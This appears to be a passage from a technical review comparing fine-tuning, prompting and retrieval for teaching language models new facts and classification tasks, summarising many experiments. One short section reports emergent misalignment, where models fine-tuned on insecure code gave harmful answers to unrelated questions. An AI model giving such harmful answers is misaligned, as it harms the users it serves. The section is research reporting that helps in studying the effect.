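A follow-up casts doubt on how far this carries over to new material. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on two invented hierarchies, with 7,140 documents for each, and wrote extra inferences for only one of them. On the other hierarchy, the model did no better than after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers also think the gain on some reversals came from extra sentences that duplicated the test questions. On this evidence, written-out inferences help the model with the questions they cover but do not teach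 it to draw new inferences. That may be enough for a shop that knows what its customers ask. A later section covers the same technique at scale on real documents.

Chaudhry and colleagues also tried training the model to reason at length before answering, with rewards for correct answers. This did carry over to the second hierarchy. On syllogisms, the model did nearly as well as when it had all the documents in the prompt, because it could recall facts one at a time and write each into its own context before recalling the next.

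Reversals with no such chain of facts remained difficult. The model's best strategy was to list people it could recall and check each one. Asked who had swum with the Kraken, it listed an architect, a hoverboard racer and a novelist, and rejected each. This works only if the model lists the right person and recalls the description correctly, and accuracy stayed well below that achieved with prompting. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned model failed even with 16 attempts per question. The researchers had also trained it to produce names from the whole list at random, so the bias towards certain names is unlikely to explain this failure.

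Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Latent learning* that training stores information in a form suited to the task at the time, while returning the original text to the prompt lets the model use it for a different task. They tested this with a retriever that always found the right training example, and generalisation improved on many of their tests. However, the model first had to learn to use retrieved text from training examples that contained both the information and a question that needed it.

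### Overfitting to the wording

To answer a reversed question, the model must produce a word that it has seen only as the starting point. A simpler test keeps the subject and the answer the same and changes only the wording. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, used such a test to separate learning a fact from learning how to respond to a request for it, which fine-tuning normally teaches together. Most of their experiments used invented countries and capitals and Pythia-410M, a small model without instruction tuning.

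1. In the first stage, one copy of the model saw 1,000 facts as statements only ("The capital of A is B"). Another copy saw the same facts as statements, questions, dialogue, instructions and lines such as "Capital of A: B".
2. In the second stage, both copies trained on identical text containing 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.
3. The researchers then tested 300 of the new facts in eight wordings.

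Both copies of the model completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:" instead, the copy trained only on statements was right 0.0% of the time, and the copy trained on five forms was right 97.7% of the time. The statement-only copy still scored 0.0% after four times as much training on the new facts.

The two copies had the same training on the new facts, so the difference must come from the first stage. The practice did not even need to involve correct facts:

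| First-stage practice | "- Capital of X:" | "The capital of X:" |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Five forms, correct capitals | 97.7% | 99.3% |
| Wrong capitals, in one form | 63.9% | 72.4% |
| Currencies, in two forms | 90.0% | 98.7% |

The 97.7% came from a test wording that appeared in neither stage but, apart from a hyphen at the front, matches one of the five practised forms. Accuracy improved much less with less familiar wordings. It rose only from 3.9% to 16.5% after "X's capital is" and fell slightly on one reworded statement. Practice with one set of request forms therefore helps mainly with similar forms.

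#### The state before the answer

Accuracy depended mostly on the last few words before the answer. Changing "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised the first copy's accuracy from 0.0% to 94.8%, while adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the request changed little. Jang and colleagues therefore looked at the hidden state at the final position, which is the list of numbers the network uses to compute the next token.

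They ran the failing request but, at one of the network's early layers, replaced this state with the one from the successful request. Accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. A state taken from a question about a different country worked almost as well, at 95.1%, so the state cannot have been supplying the answer. A random state of the same size did not restore any accuracy. Conversely, putting the failing request's state into the successful request cut accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%.

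The state also matters during learning. When the researchers shifted the state towards the states for other request forms while the model trained on ordinary statements, accuracy after "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%. They made no change to the model at test time and computed the shift without using that wording.

These results suggest how a model can overfit to wording. Fine-tuning on a statement links the fact to the internal state that this kind of statement produces just before the answer. A request with a different ending produces a different state, so the stored fact doesn't affect the output. Repeating the statement strengthens the existing link without creating another, which would explain why longer training did not help. A model that fails on a reworded question may therefore still have learned the fact.

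Reversals probably fail for a different reason. In Jang and colleagues' test, the question still contains the subject, so the model can look up the right entry once its state is suitable. A reversed question starts from the answer, and training may not have stored an entry under it.

#### Paraphrases and other models

Developers often add paraphrases to counter this kind of overfitting. Jang and colleagues found that the kind of paraphrase mattered. When they wrote 5% of the new facts in the five request forms, accuracy on the other facts with the prompt "- Capital of X:" rose to 38.1%. When they used reworded statements instead, it rose to only 0.3%.

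Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*. They trained Qwen 2 1.5B on 1,000 invented biographies, and the model answered questions much more accurately when trained on three versions of each biography than on one. In their view, learning a fact from a single document is like learning a task from one labelled example.

The choice of model may explain some of the disagreement. Without Jang and colleagues' practice stage, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a similar model, completed "- Capital of X:" correctly 60.3% of the time, compared with 4.0% for Pythia-1.4B and 4.8% for Llama-3.2-1B. After practice, all three scored 99.7%. A model that can already respond to many kinds of request has less to learn, and the large instruction-tuned models in most products have probably had far more practice. Jang and colleagues did not test any of them, so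 the 0.0% score may not be typical.

### Generalising from memorised facts

If overfitting to wording only makes facts hard to access, even a fact learned by rote should be recoverable. Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, tested this by reversing Jang and colleagues' order, teaching the facts first and giving the practice afterwards. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B memorise invented facts such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is a meaningless token that stands for "mother". There were five relations, each with its own token and 100 facts. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary questions about some of the people.

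After 20 passes over the memorised lines, the model correctly answered 36% of questions in ordinary wording. A second stage of training, with one pass over 50 facts per relation and a single question wording, raised accuracy to 76% on wordings the model had not seen. The improvement extended to people left out of the second stage and to questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. Seven other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, improved in the same way.

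More memorisation led to better generalisation. On facts about authors, with the same second stage each time, accuracy on new wordings was 35% after 3 passes of rote learning, 89% after 6 and 98% after 10. After 20 passes, a second stage with only one fact and one question wording gave 76% accuracy. Wu and colleagues showed that firmly memorised facts become usable once the model gets practice. This is compatible with Jang and colleagues' finding that more repetition did not help with an unpractised request, although it seems to contradict the usual advice to stop before a model memorises its training data.

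*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) supports this reading. In its experiments, a model fine-tuned on some subjects learned a new way to access facts from pretraining, which it could then use for subjects left out of the fine-tuning.

Wu and colleagues also report that their method did better than putting the fact in the prompt. With the fact in the prompt, the small base model gave the stated answer a high probability even when the question was about something else. This is a weakness because a RAG generator must be able to tell when a passage does not answer the question. On questions that required reasoning, however, prompting did far better. It gave 100% accuracy on reversals, compared with 26% for rote learning plus practice on other reversed facts, and 1% for ordinary fine-tuning.

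On questions that combined two facts, accuracy was 95% with the facts in the prompt and 36% after rote learning. The 36% is weak evidence that memorisation helps with reasoning, because accuracy stayed at 14% after 0, 5, 10 and 15 training passes and rose only at 20, while the score on a multiple-choice version did not change between 15 and 20 passes.

Results from a less artificial setting are consistent with this. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports up to 80% accuracy on questions similar to the fine-tuning data, but 0% both on newly introduced entities with uncommon names and on questions that needed advanced reasoning.

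### What new facts do to old ones

Fine-tuning can also change answers to questions that the new material never mentions. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this with real facts because they worried that invented ones might behave differently. Before fine-tuning PaLM 2-S, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples and sampled many answers. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

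The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy on the test questions fell as it learned them. The fall was close to linear, at about 0.8 points for each 10% of the training set made up of unknown facts the model had learned.

In the extreme case, Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on facts it did not know. When they stopped training at the point where it did best on a separate set of questions, it still correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions it had reliably got right before. After 50 passes through the training data, when it had learned the new facts completely, that figure was 55.8%. A model trained only on facts it already knew well stayed above 98%.

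Early stopping therefore protects the model mainly because training ends before the model has learned most of the new facts. It is a sensible choice for teaching a format or a style, but it does not help a developer who is fine-tuning to add the facts.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat hallucinations after fine-tuning as forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it knew. Accuracy on the test facts rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when the training data left out the unknown facts.

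#### Interference between similar names

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether new facts damage a model's existing knowledge by using up its capacity. They taught the model up to a million invented places and their countries. Some of the places had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the new names resembled real ones, and by at most 4 points when they were random. The number of facts was the same in both cases, so capacity can't account for the difference. This strengthens the earlier suspicion that interference caused the damage in Houliston and colleagues' experiments.

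Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with a simple memory model. Each subject has a key vector $k$ and each answer $y$ an output vector $u_y$. One training step on a new subject with answer $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \times \langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}}\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average output vector under the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan. If this happens often enough, Greece overtakes Italy and the model gives the wrong country. A random identifier has little overlap with Milan, so learning about it hardly affects Milan's score.

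A test with 10,000 facts and four kinds of name fits this account. Forgetting increased with the similarity of the keys before training, from 2.1 points for random identifiers to 10.3 for the most realistic names. Product ranges often contain similar names, so fine-tuning a model on the K-45 might damage its recall of facts about the K-40, although these experiments did not test product codes.

Kaplan and colleagues found two ways to limit the damage:

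- **Train only the attention layers.** The model learned the question format and kept 93% accuracy on the old facts, but it learned only 1% of the new ones.
- **Penalise changes in the model's predictions.** They saved a copy of the model after it had learned the format, then trained on the new facts with a penalty for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. This method, self-distillation, cut the loss from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts.

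With LoRA, accuracy on the old facts ended between 78% and 84% at every rank tested, compared with 91% for self-distillation. The small set of weights that LoRA adds can still change the model's output for many subjects.

### Narrow training and broad changes in behaviour

Training on a narrow task can also change a model's general behaviour, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but varying from one question to another. They found that narrow fine-tuning changed the network's internal activations in moderately to highly similar ways on the training prompts and the test questions. They could also partly predict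 which questions would get misaligned answers from the activations those questions produced before fine-tuning.

A model may be unable to use a fact it has learned when a question is reversed or reworded, yet apply a learned behaviour in situations that the developer never considered. This may be because each fact appears in only a few examples and depends on its subject, whereas the same behaviour appears throughout the training set. Jang and colleagues' practice with wrong capitals fits this explanation, since the individual answers were useless for the later test but the habit of answering that kind of request carried over to new facts.

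The shop could test whether the model can use the handbook by asking it reworded return questions. This test would not detect a lost fact about another product or a change in how the model treats customers, so the shop would also need to repeat questions the model answered well before training.

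## Trials on small labelled datasets: retrieving examples or training on them

Suppose the shop's staff have sorted 150 complaints into categories such as leak, noise and late delivery, and the shop wants a model to sort the next one. Unlike a return period, the right category isn't written in any document, so the model has to learn the staff's rule from the sorted complaints. The shop can train a model on them or put some of them in the prompt, picked either at random or by a retriever that looks for those most similar to the new one.

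### Recent comparisons

In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) compared training and prompting on 23 difficult reasoning tasks from Big-Bench Hard. They used Google's Gemma 2 models and kept 100 examples of each task for testing. They used the rest, about 150 for most tasks, for training, prompting, or both. In the combined method, they trained the model on prompts that contained other solved examples and gave it such examples again at test time. They chose these examples at random, not by similarity.

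| Model size | Examples available | Training only | Prompting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 30 | 52.8% | 57.1% | 68.7% |
| 9 billion | about 150 | 69.7% | 56.6% | 78.7% |
| 27 billion | 30 | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.3% |
| 27 billion | about 150 | 72.6% | 64.2% | 81.8% |

Prompting did better than training with 30 examples, but adding the other 120 improved only training, and by a lot. Prompting also lost its early lead when the researchers trained the 9-billion-parameter model with LoRA instead of adjusting all its weights. That model reached 59.1% on 30 examples, slightly more than prompting. The prompts did not include a description of the task, which most developers would add.

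Training alone was sensitive to its settings. When every task used the same learning rate and number of passes, the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy with about 150 labelled examples fell from 69.7% to 60.2%, while the combined method lost only a percentage point. This matters in practice because a shop with 150 labelled complaints can spare few of them for finding good settings.

A larger model can make up for much of the difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 76.6% by prompting alone. Current models are far stronger than any of these, so the methods' ranking is probably more useful than their scores.

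Two of the other tests suggest that prompting depends on what the model learned in pretraining. In one, the model read 20 binary digits and had to give the parity at each position. Training the 27-billion-parameter model on about 100 examples gave perfect accuracy, and the combined method needed about 30, but prompting stayed below 2% even with 300. In the other, translation from Kurdish and Bemba into English, both kinds of training did slightly worse than prompting. Pretraining had already taught the models to write good English, and examples in the prompt could draw on that skill without disturbing it.

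Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, removed the effect of prior knowledge by inventing formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an artificial grammar. They scored models on how reliably they gave new grammatical strings higher probability than strings with a single error, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 18 models, with up to 13 billion parameters, scored above 0.99 after training on enough strings (for example, 512). With 32 strings in the prompt, average scores for the six model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Training also beat prompting in most models when both used the same number of examples, though in three of them prompting came close.

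The advantage disappeared when the researchers changed up to five of the grammar's rules, one after another, and tested the models on each new version without further training. Trained and prompted models then did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the version closest to the original. Lampinen and colleagues found that prompted models were better at reversing a fact, but the two results don't conflict, because recognising a pattern in a new string requires no reversal.

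Ghosh and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between earlier studies to unequal conditions. Some compared models of different sizes or gave one method more examples, and others stopped training after a single pass.

### Predicting from the nearest examples

Ordinary training has to fit every example with one set of weights. If only one complaint in 150 describes a kettle that switches itself on, the model may fail to learn from it, or training may shift the weights to fit it and make other predictions worse. A nearest-neighbour method stores the complaint and uses it only when a similar one arrives.

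Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built such a store for next-word prediction and called the result kNN-LM. It works as follows:

1. Run a trained network over a collection of text. At every position, save the vector that represents the preceding words (the key) and the word that came next (the value).
2. At test time, compute the same kind of vector $f(x)$ for the current text $x$ and find the 1,024 nearest keys.
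3. Let each neighbour vote for its own value, with a weight that falls with its distance $d$:

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) \propto \sum_{i\,:\,v_i = y} e^{-d(k_i,\, f(x))}$$

4. Blend the vote with the network's own prediction:

$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

The same arithmetic works for labels. Suppose the nearest stored complaint is at distance 1 and is labelled "leak", and two others at distance 3 are labelled "noise". Their weights are 0.37, 0.05 and 0.05, so "leak" gets 79% of the vote. If the network alone gives "leak" a probability of 10%, the blend gives it 27% with $\lambda = 0.25$ and 55% with $\lambda = 0.65$. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 0.25 worked best when the store held the network's own training text, and 0.65 when it held text from a new domain.

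Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A network trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 18.65. Adding the store reduced it to 16.12, although the store contained only text that the network had already trained on. The largest improvements came with rare patterns such as names, facts and near-duplicate sentences. In one test passage about a rugby tour of 1888–89, the network gave the correct next word a probability of 12%. The store contained another sentence about the same tour, and retrieval gave the word a probability of 99.8%.

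#### Memorising or looking up

To test whether having a network memorise the rare cases itself would work as well, the researchers trained a second network without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to discourage memorisation. This network learned to predict every word of its training text perfectly, but it overfitted. Its perplexity on held-out text was 28.59, compared with 17.96 for the original.

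They then blended each form of memory with the original network. Adding the memorising network improved perplexity by 0.1, while adding the store improved it by 1.9. Both held the same training text, but the store used the original network's vectors, which still placed similar passages close together. Memorising the text had apparently made the other network worse at this.

A later paper, *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023), tested and ruled out the explanation that the store helps because it keeps the network from overfitting. Combining two of the network's internal representations recovered 55% of the benefit without retrieval. Approximate search also generalised better than exact search, which would be odd if the benefit came from remembering particular cases. A store can hold rare cases without the damage that memorising does, but this accounts for only part of the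 improvement in perplexity.

### Retrieval while the model trains

*Decoupling Knowledge from Memorization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents RetroPrompt, a method that retrieves from the labelled training set both during training and afterwards. It adds a summary of the nearest examples of each class to the input, gives more weight in training to examples whose neighbours have different labels, and blends the neighbours' vote into the final prediction.

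The researchers trained RoBERTa-large (about 350 million parameters) on nine datasets, using 4 or 16 labelled examples per class. They compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning and with prompt-style training, in which the model learns to complete a phrase such as "It was ..." with "great" or "terrible". This format lets the model use what it learned about those words in pretraining.

| Method | Average score, 16 per class | Average score, 4 per class | Trained on film reviews, tested on customer reviews | Memorisation score |
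|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 60.6 | 45.8 | 64.7 | 4.597 |
| Prompt-style training | 71.4 | 62.8 | 86.9 | 0.121 |
| Prompt-style training with retrieval | 75.6 | 67.6 | 88.8 | 0.032 |

The memorisation score, measured on film reviews, estimates how much the model's prediction for a training example would change if that example had less weight in training. A high score means that the model gets the example right mainly because it trained on it. Retrieval reduced the score and improved accuracy, but the change of format accounted for most of the improvement in every column. Chen and colleagues credit the separation of knowledge from memorisation in their title, but asking the question in a familiar form appears to matter more in their results.

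Most of the benefit from retrieval came from giving difficult examples extra weight. On TACRED, a dataset of relations between people and organisations, the full method scored 40.7, compared with 36.5 without the weighting and 38.2 without the neighbours' vote at the end. The weighting is risky because a mislabelled complaint also disagrees with its neighbours and would get extra weight.

### Matching the size of the models

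In-context learning was once thought to cope better than fine-tuning with unfamiliar data. Much of the evidence came from comparing a prompted GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with fine-tuned models about 500 times smaller. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison using the same models for both methods. They tested seven OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and gave each method 16 examples.

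The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The unfamiliar data came from HANS, a test in which the two sentences share their words whether or not one follows from the other. "The judge thanked the clerk" does not imply "The clerk thanked the judge", and a model that has learned to rely only on shared words gets this wrong.

With examples from the RTE dataset, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on HANS than the fine-tuned 125-million-parameter model. When both models had 30 billion parameters, prompting's lead shrank to 2 points. At 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning was 11 points ahead. With examples from the MNLI dataset, prompting led the smallest fine-tuned model by 7 points, but this lead disappeared at 30 billion parameters.

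Mosbach and colleagues also report that fine-tuning beat prompting at 30 billion parameters, but that result depends on how they chose which version of the model to test. For their main comparison, they picked the version from training that scored best on HANS itself. The figures above come from versions picked by accuracy on the familiar data, which is usually all a developer has. However, they found that 50 labelled examples of the unfamiliar data were enough to identify a good version.

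Results for both methods varied widely with the choice of the 16 examples, and many of the prompted models did little better than always giving the same answer. On the other task, recognising paraphrases, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models beat that baseline. The experiment undermines the claim that prompting is especially robust, but it is not strong evidence for fine-tuning.

### When hundreds of examples fit in the prompt

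Those OPT models had room for only a few dozen examples, but newer models can take thousands. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues tested how this affects the choice of examples in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024). Their models included 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, with prompts of up to 80,000 tokens.

On Banking-77, a dataset of bank customers' messages in 77 categories, choosing examples with BM25 gave 51.5 points higher accuracy than choosing them at random when the prompt contained one example. With 1,500 examples, the difference was 4.9 points. At the longest prompt lengths, it was at most 5 points on every dataset the researchers tested. They suggest that in prompts this long, attention picks out the relevant examples.

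A fixed random set also saves computation, because the system can process it once and reuse the result for every question, whereas it has to process retrieved examples afresh each time.

The 51.5 points overstate what retrieval can do for a shop with little data, because even when the prompt held one example, the retriever chose it from about 10,000 labelled examples. A shop with 150 labelled complaints could put them all in the prompt, so it would not need retrieval.

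Bertsch and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the same data. When examples were scarce, prompting generally did better than LoRA, and on most datasets LoRA never matched it, even with more examples. Training all the weights on far more examples than the prompt could hold gave the best results on most datasets. It also greatly reduced the computation needed for each answer.

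It is less clear how long accuracy keeps rising as more examples are added to the prompt. Bertsch and colleagues found gains up to 2,000 examples and no serious losses. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that three examples in the prompt matched tuning on 5,000, but that prompting accuracy fell sharply beyond 900 examples while tuning kept improving. Guo and colleagues' retrieval-based models began to decline after only 10 or 20 examples. The models and tasks differ, so a developer would have to test to find where adding examples stops helping.

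The order of the examples also matters. Randomly reordering 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many answers as reordering 10. But grouping 1,169 examples by label reduced accuracy by 25.7 points on a dataset with 151 categories. A shop that exports its complaints by category would produce this grouped order.

### Training on the neighbours at test time

A system can train its model on retrieved examples instead of putting them in the prompt. Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, did this just before the model processed each test text. Their system fetched the 50 nearest texts from a collection of 210 million and trained on them in order, starting with the nearest, taking one step on each text or several if it was long. Training on so little data would normally risk overfitting, but the changes were small and the system restored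 the original weights after each test text.

The researchers measured performance in bits per byte, which, like perplexity, is lower when the model predicts text better. Across the whole benchmark, training on the neighbours lowered the score of GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, from 1.07 to 0.85, while putting them in the prompt lowered it to 1.06. On computer code, training lowered the score from 1.95 to 0.51, and prompting lowered it to 1.88.

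This was a weak form of prompting because GPT-2 can process only about 1,000 tokens at a time and had no training in using retrieved text. A current model would probably benefit much more from the same neighbours. The test measured text prediction, and Hardt and Sun did not check whether the gains carried over to other tasks.

Duplicates are another concern, since about 4% of a sample of queries had a nearly exact match in the collection. The researchers repeated the test with the first half of each text as the query and only the second half as the target, and the results barely changed. This shows that the search did not benefit from seeing the target, but it doesn't rule out an effect from duplicates, because the first half of a copied file would still find the copy.

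The method did not always help, and on one collection of books the score worsened from 0.96 to 1.00. A model already trained on the benchmark's whole collection gained less than one that was not, which would be expected if the neighbours supply missing material.

In *Specialization after Generalization*, Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for why brief training on neighbours can also help with familiar material. They argue that even a large model has too few parameters to represent every concept well at once, and that this training focuses its limited capacity on the few concepts the current question needs. Their tests on images and text support the assumptions behind this explanation.

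The extra computation happens while the user waits. Each search took more than a second and the training steps added to that, although 20 neighbours gave most of the benefit. *Reproducibility Report* (2025) used 20 because of limits on running time. Picking the nearest texts can also waste training steps, because large collections contain many near-copies and the model may train on the same text repeatedly (*Efficient Test-Time Finetuning of LLMs via Convex Reconstruction and Gradient Caching*, 2026). Selecting for variety improves the results but takes longer.

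A compromise that takes less compute is to keep the model's weights fixed. *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) starts from the examples in the prompt and trains the model's internal representation of them. This did better than LoRA variants and than similar methods that do not start from the examples.

### Copying from retrieved examples

Nearest-neighbour voting is designed to copy the labels of the retrieved examples. If the shop's staff had mislabelled the nearest complaint in the earlier calculation, the wrong category would have received 79% of the vote. A language model given the examples could in principle detect that one of them doesn't apply, but whether it does depends partly on its training.

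In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on prompts with up to five solved examples. The tasks were translation, writing database queries and converting spoken-style commands into a formal notation. They varied how they chose the examples during training, then tested the models with examples that ranged from unrelated to nearly identical.

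Models trained with random examples in the prompt learned to ignore them. Their accuracy hardly rose even when the prompt contained a close match, and they did worse in that case than models fine-tuned without examples in the prompt. Models trained with the most similar examples made good use of a close match, but in translation they were the weakest of the fine-tuned models when none was available.

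To test for blind copying, the researchers put a paraphrase of the test sentence among the examples and then shuffled the outputs so that every example had the wrong one. A model that relies on similarity should reproduce the output attached to the paraphrase, while a model that copies indiscriminately may reproduce any of them. Indiscriminate copying was slightly more common after training with similar examples. Real prompts aren't scrambled like this, so the test shows a tendency but doesn't measure how often users would see it.

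Malu and colleagues remedied this by training on a mixture of prompts, some with random examples, some with similar ones, and some with one similar example among random ones. They also occasionally inserted a paraphrase of the target with its correct output. The resulting models were accurate, or close to the best, at every level of similarity.

Models also pick up the form of the answers. When Bertsch and colleagues gave two larger models more examples, part of the benefit came from the models giving fewer answers outside the list of valid categories. Copying the form helps if the examples are consistent, but if half of the shop's staff write "late delivery" and the other half write "delivery: late", the model will probably reproduce both.

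### When retrieved examples help

Retrieving examples beats training on them only when labels are scarce relative to the difficulty of the task but the retriever still has enough examples to choose from. In Malu and colleagues' database tests, the labelled pool was so small that picking the most similar examples was almost the same as picking at random. In Bornschein and colleagues' tests, training overtook prompting at between 30 and 150 examples, although combining the two worked better than either alone.

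Having many categories makes each one rare, even in a larger dataset. In Bertsch and colleagues' dataset with 151 categories, a thousand randomly chosen examples include fewer than seven from each category on average. This was also the dataset on which neither kind of fine-tuning ever beat prompting with the same number of examples.

Retrieval has its clearest advantage when the data changes. Khandelwal and colleagues tested a network trained on Wikipedia on books and measured a perplexity of 34.84. Connecting a store of other books reduced this to 20.47 without any further training, while a network trained on books reached 11.89. The store thus provided more than half of the reduction achieved by training on books. The shop could update such a store the day a new product arrives. It would also have to remove old cases whenever staff changed the sorting rule, because those complaints would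 still resemble new ones but have the wrong labels.

Retrieving examples depends on a measure of similarity that matches the task. If the task is to sort complaints by fault, the best match for a complaint about a leaking K-40 kettle is a leak from a different kettle, rather than a late K-40 delivery. In Chen and colleagues' tests on customer reviews, accuracy was 91.9% when the system compared the model's own vectors at the blank it had to fill, 89.5% when it compared words using BM25, and 89.0% when it compared general-purpose vectors for whole sentences. Bertsch and colleagues found that the better of two retrievers for short prompts varied by dataset.

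The shop can check its similarity measure before building anything. For each of its 150 complaints, it can find the nearest of the other 149 and count how often the two have the same label. If the labels match only slightly more often than they do in random pairs, the retriever is matching complaints on something other than the fault.

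## Comparisons on real document collections

Unlike the experiments with invented facts, comparisons on real documents also test retrieval. Researchers index a collection for a RAG system, train a copy of the model on the same collection, and ask both the same questions. RAG did better in nearly all of these comparisons in 2023 and 2024, but some trained models did better than RAG in 2026. Some of the later researchers trained on far more text and used different retrievers and different kinds of test question, and any of these choices can change which method does better.

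### RAG's early lead

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) compared RAG with continued pretraining in three 7-billion-parameter models. Their first test used multiple-choice exam questions in five subjects, such as anatomy and prehistory, with Wikipedia articles as the document collection. RAG did better than continued pretraining in 28 of 30 comparisons, though often by only a few points, probably because the models already knew much of the material. The comparison also slightly favours RAG, because the researchers tried one to five passages per question and the main results give the best of the five scores. On one chemistry test, Mistral's accuracy ranged from 47% to 54% depending on the number of passages, and the researchers found no rule for choosing that number in advance.

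They then tested facts that could not have been in the models' pretraining data. GPT-4 wrote questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, and 910 remained after a manual check. Each had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on the text | Trained with ten paraphrases | RAG | RAG with the paraphrase-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
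| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 82.6% |

Training on the original text alone barely helped Mistral and pushed Llama 2 below chance. Accuracy rose steadily as Ovadia and colleagues added paraphrases, which makes sense if a model ties a fact to the wording it trained on. Even with ten paraphrases of every passage, the trained models scored 19 to 31 points below RAG.

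This test suited RAG well because GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage in the index and made it specific enough to stand alone. A shop's customers often ask less specific questions. Someone who asks whether they can still send back "the silver one", for example, gives a search engine little to match.

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, tested language models on simple factual questions, many about obscure people and things. They fine-tuned twelve models, with 80 million to 11 billion parameters, on question-answer pairs that another model had written from the opening summaries of Wikipedia pages. They also tested an "ideal" retriever that always returned the summary of the right page. On PopQA, one of three question sets, Mistral answered 21% of questions correctly without fine-tuning or retrieval,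 31% after fine-tuning and 80% with the right summary in the prompt.

Since no real retriever is ideal, they also tested four real ones with four of the models. BM25 ranked the right summary first for only 40% of PopQA questions, and with its top result in the prompt, Mistral's accuracy was 50%. DPR, a trained retriever, found the right summary 59% of the time and raised accuracy to 60%. Mistral's accuracy was 20 to 31 points lower with real retrievers than with an ideal one. But even with the weakest retriever, RAG was more accurate than training alone for all four models on all three question sets.

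Obscurity probably helped RAG in two ways. The models had learned least about the least popular subjects, and retrieval was more accurate for those subjects, which Soudani and colleagues attribute to there being fewer misleading pages about them. A range of kettles would also be obscure, but retrieval would not have the same advantage if their manuals were nearly identical and so easy to confuse.

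### Whether the gains add up

Ovadia and colleagues found that training the generator made RAG worse on recent events, but in an agricultural study, *RAG vs Fine-tuning*, Balaguer, Benara and colleagues (2024) found that combining the two methods improved accuracy. They extracted text from PDFs, generated questions and answers from it, fine-tuned on them and used GPT-4 to evaluate the results. Their models included Llama 2 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by more than 6 percentage points, and RAG added another 5. In one experiment, the fine-tuned model used information from several regions to answer questions about a specific one, and answer similarity rose from 47% to 72%.

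The kind of training may explain the disagreement. When Soudani and colleagues trained all the weights of StableLM2, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, its accuracy on PopQA with the ideal summary in the prompt fell from 76% to 33%. The training data consisted of short questions and answers, so the model had probably learned to answer without reading a passage. With QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory, training on the same pairs raised accuracy to 82%. (RAFT, a method that a later section covers, puts passages in the training prompts.)

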